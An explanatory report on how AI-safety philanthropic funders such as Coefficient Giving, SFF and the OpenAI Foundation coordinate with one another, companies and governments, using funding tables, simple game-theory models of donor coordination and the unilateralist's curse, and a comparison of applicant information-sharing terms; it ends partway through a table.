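# How AI-safety funders coordinate with one another, with AI companies and with governments

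## Who funds AI safety, and what coordination means

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. That harm could come from people misusing the systems, for instance to design a pathogen, or from the systems acting in ways their developers did not intend. AI companies do a good deal of this work, and governments do some. Universities, non-profit laboratories, think tanks and training programmes do the rest, mostly with money from a small number of philanthropic funders. One of them, Coefficient Giving, supplied roughly 70 per cent of the known philanthropic money in 2025.

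AI safety has so few funders that a decision by one changes what the others' money can do. A large grant may fill a gap that another funder was about to fill, or leave the recipient dependent on a single donor. Coordination, in the broad sense, is any arrangement by which one funder takes account of another's decisions when making its own, from exchanging notes to sharing a budget.

### The philanthropic funders

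Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, looks for organisations worth supporting, investigates them and recommends grants. Most of the money belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its staff sometimes find excellent opportunities that Good Ventures declines, such as some conservative policy groups. Coefficient can take these to other donors. In October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. Across all its causes, it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Some donors are therefore coordinated through a single organisation, whose staff advise several of them.

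Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation named Resolution, is about as large as the combined known 2025 giving of all the other funders in the table below.

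Those other funders appear in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the public grant platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 and for most of its existence gave away only the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time evaluators value the applications, and software turns their valuations into recommended grants, a procedure called the S-process. Longview Philanthropy mainly recommends grants to wealthy donors, who make the final decision, but it also has its own funds. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit formerly called Polaris Ventures, supports work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between such systems. It also gives to animal welfare.

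Two of the funders, the Astralis Foundation and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), pool money from many donors. Astralis, with arms in the UK and Sweden, focuses on Asia and Europe and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, started AISTOF in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It has about one full-time employee. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly funds academic research.

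The OpenAI Foundation, a newcomer among these funders, is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth rises and falls with the company's value. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its programme on "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

In the table, "own" marks a figure that the funder or its staff stated, and "estimate" marks one that Manifund worked out or took from someone else. The rows follow the bulletin, and those for Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation also draw on the funders' pages.

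| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M (estimate); $351M (own) | Over $1B (own) | The estimate is the sum of two public grant lists; the own figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 (estimate) | $250M (estimate) | The Foundation itself has given only "more than $130 million", for grants it was finalising in June 2026 |
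| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60M (own) | $200M (own) | A staff member's post for 2025; hiring material, since withdrawn, for 2026 |
| Macroscopic | $30M (estimate) | Up to $100M (own) | The 2026 figure covers all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | About $100M (own) | A job posting of August 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M (own) | $64M (own) | Main round only; three smaller rounds are pending |
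| Lightcone Commons | $0 | About $45M (own) | First round of a new shared platform |
| AISTOF | About $15M (estimate) | $40M (estimate) | "Private communications" for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M (own) | $20M (estimate) | No published total for its 2026 calls |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost nothing (own) | $11M (estimate) | Projection from running totals |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10M (estimate) | A pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
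| Manifund | $6M (own) | $8M (estimate) | Projection from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M (own) | $4M (estimate) | Formerly the Long-Term Future Fund |

Coefficient's two figures for 2025 differ because they cover different sets of grants. Manifund added the $324.3 million on the list of Coefficient's AI fund to $85.0 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks, and the public lists leave out some large grants. The $1 billion for 2026 is firmer. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, had already given that approximate amount in the spring for AI grants from Good Ventures alone, with money from dozens of advised donors to come on top. (Coefficient has also promised a separate $1 billion this year to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to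 GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), and the two sums are easy to confuse.)

The second-largest entry for 2026, $250 million, is among the least well supported. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba mentions more than $130 million in grants under preparation and over $1 billion in a year across several programmes, including medical research, but does not mention $250 million. As of 1 November, the Foundation had not published a list of the resilience grants. The AISTOF figure is also uncertain, since Manifund's own grants database puts the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while the bulletin puts it at $40 million.

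If the columns are accurate, Coefficient's share will fall from about 70 per cent in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. That would change what coordination involves. When one funder supplies most of the money, the others mainly need to know its plans. Once several funders can each give $100 million or more, Coefficient needs to know their plans too.

Some of the thirteen rows draw on the same money, however. Moskovitz, whose foundation backs Coefficient, also paid $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main round this year, and he and Tallinn both put money into the first round of Lightcone Commons. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot, a training organisation that now makes small grants. Adding up a column therefore counts some dollars twice, as Manifund warns.

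### Companies, their industry body and governments

Companies also support outside safety research, sometimes in kind. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This commitment should be counted separately from cash grants because computing power cannot pay salaries. Mercor, a firm whose platform gives AI developers access to human experts, set aside $5 million in September.

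The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body of the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its *Membership* page also lists Amazon and Meta. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for trade associations in American tax law. According to its *Our mission*, member companies fund it through fees, their representatives sit on its board, and it does not lobby. It works to identify good safety practice, support standards, advance the science of frontier safety, and help companies, governments and researchers share information.

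The sharing can serve commercial ends as well as safety. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, three members were using the Forum in April 2026 to swap information about rivals who train models on the outputs of American ones. The Forum is not a philanthropy, but it manages the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* introduced the fund as a joint venture of four companies and four philanthropic partners. The Forum is also separate from the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

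Governments fund AI safety through research programmes. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that combines government money with support from philanthropic funders, including Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, and companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

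### Four things that people call coordination

Funders may simply exchange information, especially about grant applicants: who is applying, which funders have already agreed to support them, and what past grants achieved. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, about rivalry between the camps around Anthropic and OpenAI. Berger answered that "we try to be collegial and share notes". He said Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation overlap on AI resilience, and spoke of comparing notes on disease research, which a former colleague of his now leads at the Foundation. This is good evidence that the two funders are in contact, but it doesn't show whether they discuss particular AI safety grantees. Each also remains free to ignore what it hears from the other.

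Dividing up a field goes further, because one funder stops doing something on the understanding that another will do it. In September 2026 Coefficient handed BlueDot its programme of grants for people changing careers into AI safety, along with a grant to support the programme, and it now sends those applicants to BlueDot. More often the division is less explicit. One funder is known to be reluctant to support certain groups, as Good Ventures is with some conservative ones, and others fund them instead.

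In co-funding, two or more funders knowingly pay parts of the same budget. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered grantees a formal match of one dollar for each dollar they raise elsewhere, to make them less dependent on one source. The terms of such a match make it explicit that other funders are contributing. A list of donors is weaker evidence of co-funding. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research organisation FAR.AI thanks Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund, among others, for commitments made during 2025. These funders chose the same recipient, but they may have done so separately, without agreeing on who would pay for what.

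Setting priorities jointly means funders decide together what research they want before anyone applies. Schmidt Sciences did this in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the British government's research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Their single call offered up to $10 million in total, in awards of up to $1 million each, for research on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. Because Google DeepMind, a company laboratory, took part, the call differs from an agreement between two foundations to share costs.

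More coordination is not always better. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI capabilities were making technical safety work more worthwhile. It is glad that AISTOF was already funding some of that work independently. If AISTOF had followed the larger funder's lead, it might have been slow too.

### Two grants to one organisation

People who worry about poor coordination usually have waste in mind, which can mean two different problems. Suppose a research group, Harbour Lab (an invented name), needs $1 million for next year: $700,000 for salaries and $300,000 for computing. Foundation A pays the whole million. Foundation B, unaware of this, sends $300,000 for the computing. B's gift is a duplicate grant, because it pays for costs that A has already covered. Harbour Lab may return the money or hold it in reserve. If B agrees to let the lab hire two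 more researchers with it instead, the grant is no longer a duplicate, but it may still be wasteful if the lab had no room for more funding, meaning that it couldn't use the extra money well.

In planned co-funding, A and B talk first, and A pays the salaries while B pays for the computing. Their grants cover different costs, and the lab does not collapse if one foundation leaves. But a grants database will show two grants to Harbour Lab in the same year whether or not the funders planned them together, so a reader cannot tell the two cases apart without the lab's budget.

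Duplicated assessment wastes time, and it can occur even when no money is wasted. If A's staff spend 60 hours reading the lab's plans, calling referees and checking its accounts, and B's staff then spend 60 hours doing the same, the two funders may still split the budget perfectly. B may also decline after doing all that work, leaving no second grant as evidence of the duplication.

This could well be the more expensive problem. Coefficient says that staff time is its main constraint, and Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $1 million for every 60 hours of an 1,800-hour working year. On those numbers, B's repeated investigation delays grants worth roughly Harbour Lab's entire budget. The estimate is crude, and it relies on a recruitment post, where Coefficient had every reason to stress how much a new hire would matter. But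 even a third of that amount would be a lot to delay for one set of phone calls. However, B's staff might catch something that A's missed, so not all of the second 60 hours is wasted.

### What leaves a record

Evidence about AI-safety funding and coordination comes from formal models of giving, funders' own statements, the rules and results of shared grant platforms, grant databases, announcements of joint programmes, disclosures of financial and staff ties, and government documents. Most of these sources record formal arrangements much better than private conversations between grantmakers. Grantmakers don't have to publish those conversations, and a frank opinion of a named organisation could damage it or break a confidence. Muehlhauser counts "special funder access to private information about grantees" among Coefficient's advantages, and when a commenter named five organisations that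 could use more money, he declined to discuss them individually. Public records sometimes show a connection between funders without showing what they discuss. For example, Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI, but no public record shows what he advises or what he learns there about other funders' plans. The lack of a record is therefore weak evidence that two funders did not talk.

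## What models of giving predict when several funders like the same projects

Private conversations between grantmakers may leave no record, but simple models can show what each funder stands to gain or lose by having them.

### The giver's dilemma

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the basic problem in a post on its blog, *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (Karnofsky, 2014). He imagined two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns of Bob's plans, she can leave the charity to him and spend her money elsewhere, and Bob can do the same to her, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. Karnofsky's ideal was for them both to be honest and pay half each.

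Good Ventures was giving more to GiveWell's recommended charities than all the individual donors combined. It could have waited until the end of the year and topped each charity up to a target, but then a $1,000 gift from an individual would have reduced Good Ventures' grant by $1,000. Donors in effective altruism call this displacement "funging". To avoid it, GiveWell and Good Ventures agreed to announce the large grants before most individuals gave.

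A donor who planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections, posed a harder problem. GiveWell thought the charity should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor thought $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the planned gift, it would have recommended $1 million less from others, and the total would have stayed at about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet, the total would have reached about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between those totals, at $6.8 million. In *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II*, published the same month, GiveWell offered similar terms to any donor who wrote in to disagree with its targets.

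The compromise reduces donors' incentive to hide their gifts but doesn't remove it. The donor who reported the gift added $500,000 to the charity's total, but could have added the full $1 million by not reporting it. GiveWell accepted that some donors might wait or fail to report their gifts, though it expected few to do so.

### A worked game

Suppose funders A and B have $1 million each. Project X needs $1 million and is worth 10 to each of them, and any money beyond that adds nothing. Each funder also has a project of its own, worth 6 to itself and 1 to the other funder. The table lists A's result first, then B's.

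| | B funds X | B funds its own project |
|---|---|---|
| A funds X | 10, 10 | 11, 16 |
| A funds its own project | 16, 11 | 7, 7 |

If A is sure that B will pay for X, A does better with its own project (16 instead of 10), but if A is sure that B won't, A does better to pay for X itself (11 instead of 7). So there are two stable outcomes, each with one funder paying for X and the other funding its own project. Each funder prefers the outcome in which the other pays for X.

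If they cannot talk, there is also an equilibrium in which each chooses at random. Let q be the probability that B funds X. A can then expect 10q + 11(1 − q), or 11 − q, from funding X, and 16q + 7(1 − q), or 7 + 9q, from funding its own project. A will choose at random only if these are equal, which happens when q = 0.4. By the same reasoning, A also funds X with probability 0.4. Both fund X 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), neither does 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and each can expect 10.6.

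If the two funders talk, they can split the cost of X, with each putting $500,000 into X and $500,000 into its own project. If half the money buys half the value, each funder gets 10 from X, 3 from its own project and 0.5 from the other's, for a total of 13.5.

When the two funders don't talk, they lose more from leaving X unfunded than from both funding it. Their results add up to 27 when exactly one of them pays for X, 20 when both do and 14 when neither does. Without talking they average 21.2, a loss of 5.8, of which 4.7 comes from X going unfunded and 1.1 from duplicate grants. Unfunded projects are also harder to find than duplicates, because they don't appear in a grants database.

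Splitting the cost also produces no more value than having one funder pay for everything, since both arrangements add up to 27. If A and B tossed a coin to decide who pays, each would still expect 13.5, and only one of them would have to investigate X. Michelle Hutchinson similarly argued in a comment under GiveWell's post that if Alice and Bob have similar values and trust each other's judgement, one can fund the charity while the other funds the next-best option they find together.

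Once the funders have agreed on a split, they don't need a contract to keep to it. If B is certain to pay half, the remaining $500,000 is worth 10 to A if it completes X and only 3 if it goes to A's own project. Completing X would still be the better choice for A if its share were 90 per cent. Because every division of the cost is stable in this way, the funders may haggle over which one to choose, and a funder that can convince the other it will pay nothing gets 16. A rule fixed in advance, such as equal shares, is useful mainly because it removes the need to haggle.

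### Fixed shares between a large donor and many small ones

Good Ventures could not negotiate with thousands of individual donors as it could with another foundation, and in 2016 Karnofsky asked S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, what it should do instead. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali thought it defensible for the large donor to commit to a fixed share of each funding gap, since it would move first and leave everyone else a clear target. He knew of no theoretical work on GiveWell's particular problem.

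The conversation also produced a compromise, in which Good Ventures would pay half of a charity's funding gap, wait for individuals to give, and then fill half of what was left. On a gap of $1 million, if individuals gave $200,000, Good Ventures would pay $500,000 and later $150,000, leaving the charity $150,000 short. Each extra dollar from an individual would reduce Good Ventures' second payment by 50 cents.

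Even a large donor that pays a fixed share of a funding gap can end up giving less because of small donors' gifts. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that an unfilled gap can carry over into the next year. If the large donor always pays half of whatever gap it finds, it pays $500,000 of the same $1 million gap and leaves $500,000. A $100,000 gift from someone else lowers the remainder to $400,000, so the next year the large donor pays $200,000 instead of $250,000. That offsets half of the gift, and the total offset grows each year that the gap lasts.

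*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that the policy treats small donors as opponents before they have done anything to deserve it. Ali's view gives this some support, since he thought donors might take a couple of years to notice that their gifts made no difference, though they would notice eventually. Foundation staff would probably notice sooner, because tracking other funders is part of their job.

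### When only the total matters

In older models of public goods, such as *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), each person divides their wealth between private consumption and a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it. The paper assumes that people care about the total amount of the public good but not about who supplied it, and that they treat other people's gifts as fixed when deciding how much to give. For a foundation, "private consumption" can stand for causes that the other funders don't care about.

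Under these assumptions there is a single equilibrium, and a small transfer of wealth from one contributor to another doesn't change the total given. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) prove a version of this result in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. A contributor who has wealth w and sees others giving g chooses as if they had w + g to spend. If people want more of the public good when they are richer, each total they might choose corresponds to exactly one value of w + g. Adding up these values for all the contributors gives an equation that determines the equilibrium total from their combined wealth, regardless of how it is divided among them.

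Suppose two donors have $10 million and $8 million, and each wants the public good to receive half the sum of their own money and the other donor's gift. They give $4 million and $2 million, for a total of $6 million, and each keeps $6 million. If $1 million moves from the richer donor to the poorer one, each has $9 million, gives $3 million and still keeps $6 million, so the total doesn't change. But a large enough transfer in the other direction raises the total. If the donors have $13 million and $5 million, the poorer one gives nothing and the richer one gives $6.5 million.

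The donors also give too little. Exactly this half-and-half behaviour follows if a donor's satisfaction is the amount it keeps multiplied by the size of the public good, both in millions of dollars. Each donor in the first case then scores 6 × 6 = 36. If each gave $4.5 million of its $9 million, each would score 4.5 × 9 = 40.5, but neither will do so alone. Matching can help. In research that Faias and colleagues review, small matching grants always leave everyone better off if everyone is already contributing. Coefficient's matching offers are a rough practical equivalent.

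The theorem implies that moving a million dollars from Coefficient to Longview would leave total spending on AI safety unchanged, but there are good reasons to doubt this. Barbieri and Malueg show that when donors don't know each other's incomes, a dollar from one source can displace more or less than a dollar from others. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) argues that it is untenable to assume donors care about their own gifts only because they add to the total. Many people enjoy giving or want others to see them give, as Ali told Karnofsky. The theory also predicts that only the richest will give when there are many potential contributors, a result of Andreoni's that Faias and colleagues cite. Yet about a dozen smaller funders support AI safety alongside Coefficient. They probably have different goals, judge projects differently, or care about what they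 themselves achieve.

### Dividing fixed budgets among many charities

Most foundations have already decided to give their money away, so the harder question for them is where it should go. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each donor has a fixed budget and judges a distribution of money by whichever of their favoured charities is worst funded. A donor's utility is the smallest value of δ(x)/v(x) among those charities, where δ(x) is the money charity x receives and v(x) is the weight the donor places on it. Economists call these Leontief preferences.

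In their example, one donor has $900 and supports charities P, Q and R, and another has $100 and supports R and S. If both split their money evenly without talking, P and Q get $300 each, R gets $350 and S gets $50. If R then publishes what it received, the second donor can see that the first has covered R and send the whole $100 to S next time. P, Q and R then get $300 each and S gets $100, and neither donor can do better by moving money.

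Under these preferences there is always exactly one such equilibrium, and no other distribution would make one donor better off without hurting another. Donors reach it without a central body by responding to each other's past gifts, as long as charities disclose what they receive. If a central body divides the money instead, no donor or group of donors can gain by lying to it about their preferences.

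That result strongly favours informal coordination, but it depends heavily on the kind of preferences donors have. Brandt and colleagues show that the equilibrium stays the same if donors instead care about all their charities, with diminishing returns to each (Cobb-Douglas preferences, in which the amounts are multiplied together), but the donors could then do better. Moving $6 each from P and Q and $2 from S to R would raise the first donor's product from 300 × 300 × 300, or 27 million, to 294 × 294 × 314, or about 27.1 million, and the second donor's from 300 × 100 = 30,000 to 314 × 98 = 30,772. Both would gain because each had ignored how its money for R benefited the other. Most AI safety projects have diminishing returns, so funders who only watch each other's grants will tend to give too little to the projects they share.

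The problem is more severe if each dollar given to a project is worth as much as the last. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption and describes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two funders has one dollar. A dollar spent on a funder's own pet project is worth 1.2 to that funder and nothing to the other, while a dollar spent on a shared project is worth 1 to both. Each does better by funding its pet project whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.2, when they could have had 2 each by funding the shared project. In the game with project X, an agreed split held without enforcement because X needed every promised dollar. Here a funder gains 0.2 by moving its dollar to its pet project, so the two need some way to bind themselves.

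Brandl and colleagues propose the Nash product rule, which divides the combined money to maximise the product of the funders' utilities, each raised to the power of that funder's contribution. In the example, it puts both dollars into the shared project. The rule spends each funder's money only on projects that the funder finds acceptable, and an extra dollar from a funder always increases spending on its acceptable projects by at least a dollar. But a funder can gain by pretending to dislike a popular project so that others pay for it. Earlier results cited in the paper show that every efficient rule is open to some manipulation of this kind, unless one participant dictates the outcome.

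The paper cites a 2017 request for such mechanisms that Muehlhauser wrote for Coefficient. But grantmakers could not adopt the rule unchanged, because real organisations run out of room for more funding, and a popular project with constant returns never would.

### The unilateralist's curse

In the models so far, every project has been worth something to somebody. But some projects do harm, and then it can be a problem that any funder can pay for them alone. In AI safety, such a project might be research that turns out to speed up dangerous capabilities, or a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against regulation.

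Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want to serve the common good and can each take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with random error. A harmful action therefore goes ahead if just one person overestimates its value enough to think it worth taking. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who in 1859 imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, where they became the country's most hated pest. Many others could have done the same and had not.

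If each of N funders approves a harmful project with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 10 per cent chance of error, that is 10 per cent for one funder, 41 per cent for five and 79 per cent for fifteen. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic funder decides whether the project goes ahead, and in a larger group that funder is likely to overestimate the project's value by more.

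The paper's simplest remedy is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If that is impractical, each person can act only when their estimate clears a higher bar, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their own estimate because the winner has probably overestimated the prize. In the paper's model, where estimates and true values vary equally, the best bar rises from zero for one person to 0.54 standard deviations for two people and 1 for four. People can also defer to an existing institution, hold a majority vote, or imagine how one would go.

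Another remedy is to let one arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest, make the decision. This removes the unilateralist's curse, but the paper doesn't recommend it because nothing corrects that person's mistakes. A field with only one large funder comes close to this arrangement.

All of these remedies except sharing evidence carry the risk of stopping good projects. To see how much, suppose that each funder has a 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful project and a 60 per cent chance of approving a good one. (The 60 per cent is an invented figure, chosen because grantmakers often disagree about good projects too.)

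| Who has to approve | Chance that a harmful project gets money | Chance that a good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 10% | 60% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 99% |
| A majority of five | 1% | 68% |
| All five | 0.001% | 8% |

Requiring a majority almost eliminates harmful grants but loses nearly a third of the good projects. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how common and how bad the harmful projects are. If one proposal in twenty is harmful, the majority rule is better only if a harmful project does more than about fifteen times as much damage as a good project does good. That could be true of work that spreads dangerous knowledge, but it's hard to believe of an ordinary fellowship or workshop.

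The last row of the table shows what Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling, where any one person can block an action that needs everyone to take part. It can happen in co-funding, when a project is too expensive for one foundation and each funder makes its grant conditional on all the others.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that history seems to count against them, because dissidents who ignored their contemporaries started much of what people now regard as progress. They reply that successes may simply be easier to remember than failures, and that in the past the curse may have offset too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the concession about history central to its case against the principle. Funders can usefully ask whether the field already leans towards caution, and Coefficient's slowness on technical safety work suggests that at least sometimes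 it does.

### One large funder or two

One argument for having two funders of Coefficient's present size, rather than one twice as large, is that organisations would depend less on a single funder. When one funder pays most of an organisation's budget and nobody else could take over, one programme officer can close it on an uncertain judgement, and its managers may start planning around what that officer is likely to think. A blind spot at the only large funder also goes uncorrected, and a scandal or a lost fortune there hurts everybody at once. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund, which was much smaller than Coefficient, collapsed too.

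The considerations on the other side are the time and effort that coordination takes, the shortage of experienced grantmakers and the unilateralist's curse. The models give some idea of how large these are.

In the game with project X, a single funder with $2 million would pay for X and one of the other projects, for a combined value of 27. Two funders who never spoke would average 21.2, but they could also reach 27 if they agreed who would pay for what. For projects of that kind, the only disadvantage of having two funders is the time they need to reach an agreement.

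The curse grows with the number of funders. At the invented approval rates above, adding a second independent funder raises a good project's chance of getting money from 60 to 84 per cent and a harmful one's from 10 to 19 per cent. That looks worthwhile unless the harmful projects are very bad. A fifth funder, however, adds only 1.5 percentage points to the first figure and 6.6 to the second. These numbers support having a second large funder and perhaps a third, but in a field with ten or fifteen, most harmful projects would find a backer unless the funders shared what they knew.

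The shortage of grantmakers is a stronger objection. Splitting one team of twenty into two teams of ten creates no new grantmakers, and if both teams investigate every large application, they will assess fewer applications in total. A new foundation that hires its staff from Coefficient would mostly move the shortage from one organisation to the other. But a single organisation can only hire and train people so fast. If donations grow faster than that, the extra money goes unspent, and a second organisation that finds its staff elsewhere could spend it sooner.

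Two large funders are probably better than one twice the size, if the second has its own grantmakers and judgement. Ideally, its wealth would also come from a different source. The OpenAI Foundation only partly meets this last condition, because a slump in AI shares could hurt both it and any new foundation funded by Anthropic shares at the same time.

### When shared information makes errors alike

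Funders are supposed to compare notes to avoid duplication and the unilateralist's curse, but a second funder helps because it makes different mistakes from the first. If fifteen funders always made the same mistakes, they would fund 10 per cent of harmful projects and 60 per cent of good ones, just as one funder would. How far talking pushes funders towards making the same mistakes depends on what they tell each other.

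Funders can share their plans with little harm, but sharing their verdicts on projects is riskier. If funder A tells funder B that it will pay a lab's salaries, B learns what the lab still needs and can judge the lab's quality for itself. If B hears that A's experienced staff have turned the lab down, B may not investigate and so may repeat A's mistake if A was wrong. Similarly, if all the donors Coefficient advises follow its advice on a project, their decisions reflect only one opinion of that project.

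Sharing evidence also makes funders' decisions more alike, but it can leave funders much better off. Suppose a project's true value is −1, and each funder's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A funder who approves projects with positive estimates will approve this one 16 per cent of the time. If five such funders act separately, at least one will fund it 58 per cent of the time. If they average their estimates, the error shrinks by a factor of √5, and they approve the project only about 1 per cent of the time. They would approve a project worth +1 about 99 per cent of the time. Pooling all the information also does better than the other remedies in the model of Bostrom and colleagues.

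Averaging the five estimates reduces the error only if they rest on separate evidence. If all five funders relied on the same referee, averaging their views would leave the error at 16 per cent, but their agreement would make them more confident. Funders who hire from the same small circle and read the same forecasts about AI run a milder version of this risk, even if they never discuss a grant. As a simple precaution, each funder could write down its own assessment, and where its evidence came from, before hearing what the others think.

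## What funders and grantees say about sharing information

Funders tend to explain how they share information when they are looking for donors or applicants. For example, Coefficient Giving described its work with other donors in an October 2025 article that asked for more of them. It invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to AI safety to contact it.

### Coefficient Giving's advice to other donors

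Coefficient Giving recommends a set of grants to these donors every quarter or year, chosen to suit their interests, and helps them judge opportunities they find themselves. It also introduces them to Longview Philanthropy and AISTOF, which work independently of it. Donors who use these services learn what Coefficient thinks of many organisations, and Coefficient presumably learns what they plan to fund. It usually advises donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money, partly because policy groups benefit from funders who suit their political setting.

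More than 20 donors hear the same opinions from Coefficient, but they probably don't all act on them in the same way. In a footnote to an earlier version of its call for AI governance proposals, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's former name) said that each of these donors gave far less than it did, was usually interested in only a narrow subset of the grants it recommended, and typically had other advisers too.

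Coefficient claims that the grants it can recommend to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the grants that Good Ventures considers barely worth making. Good Ventures has declined some of the recommended grants. Others are attractive because of what Coefficient calls an "implicit match".

### How an implicit match works

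Many of Coefficient's main grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. A hypothetical policy institute might need $3 million for next year but refuse to take more than half of its income from Coefficient. If other funders have given $1 million, the institute can take at most $1 million from Coefficient, even if Coefficient would give the remaining $2 million. If a new donor then gives $200,000, the institute can accept another $200,000 from Coefficient, and its income rises from $2 million to $2.4 million.

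A stricter limit makes the match smaller. If the institute will take at most a share c of its income from Coefficient, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept another c/(1 − c) dollars from Coefficient. That is one dollar when c is a half, 67 cents when c is 40 per cent and 50 cents when c is a third.

The match also stops once the institute's budget is full. When other funders have given $1.5 million, Coefficient can pay the remaining $1.5 million, and any further gift replaces Coefficient's money instead of attracting more. Donors therefore need to know what everyone else has pledged to tell whether a gift will bring the institute twice its value or add nothing.

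Even when the match works, Coefficient has to take the matching dollar from another grant. If a dollar is worth k times as much at the institute as in Coefficient's marginal grant, the donor's dollar achieves k and the matching dollar adds k − 1, for a total of 2k − 1. The match adds nothing if k is 1, but the donor's total return is 2 if k is 1.5 and 5 if k is 3. The match alone could therefore account for Coefficient's claim of two to five times, even if no grantee is five times better than the rest. But Coefficient's article includes no calculation, and Coefficient was advertising its own advice.

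The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers explicit matches, which it calls Matching Pledges, at rates such as two to one. In *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, SFF tells applicants that opting in will give them more weight in its recommendations. It reasons that a $100,000 pledge that attracts another $100,000 does more good than an ordinary $100,000 grant, but this is true only if the donors who respond would otherwise have spent their money on something less useful.

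### What applicants agree to

Application forms are the clearest public evidence that funders pass information to each other, because they set out what will happen to applicants' documents. The table compares the terms in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules, and the practice that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers described in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). It also includes two funders from outside AI safety, the Meta charity funding circle and the Gates Foundation.

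| Funder | What it may share | With whom | Can the applicant refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Application materials | Other potential funders | Yes, on the form |
| Coefficient Giving | The application | Its outside advisers | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | The application | Its evaluators, and funders it thinks may be interested | No |
| Long-Term Future Fund | The application | Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund | Yes, and the managers tell applicants when they pass it on |
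| Meta charity funding circle | The application | Other interested funders | Yes, by answering a yes-or-no question |
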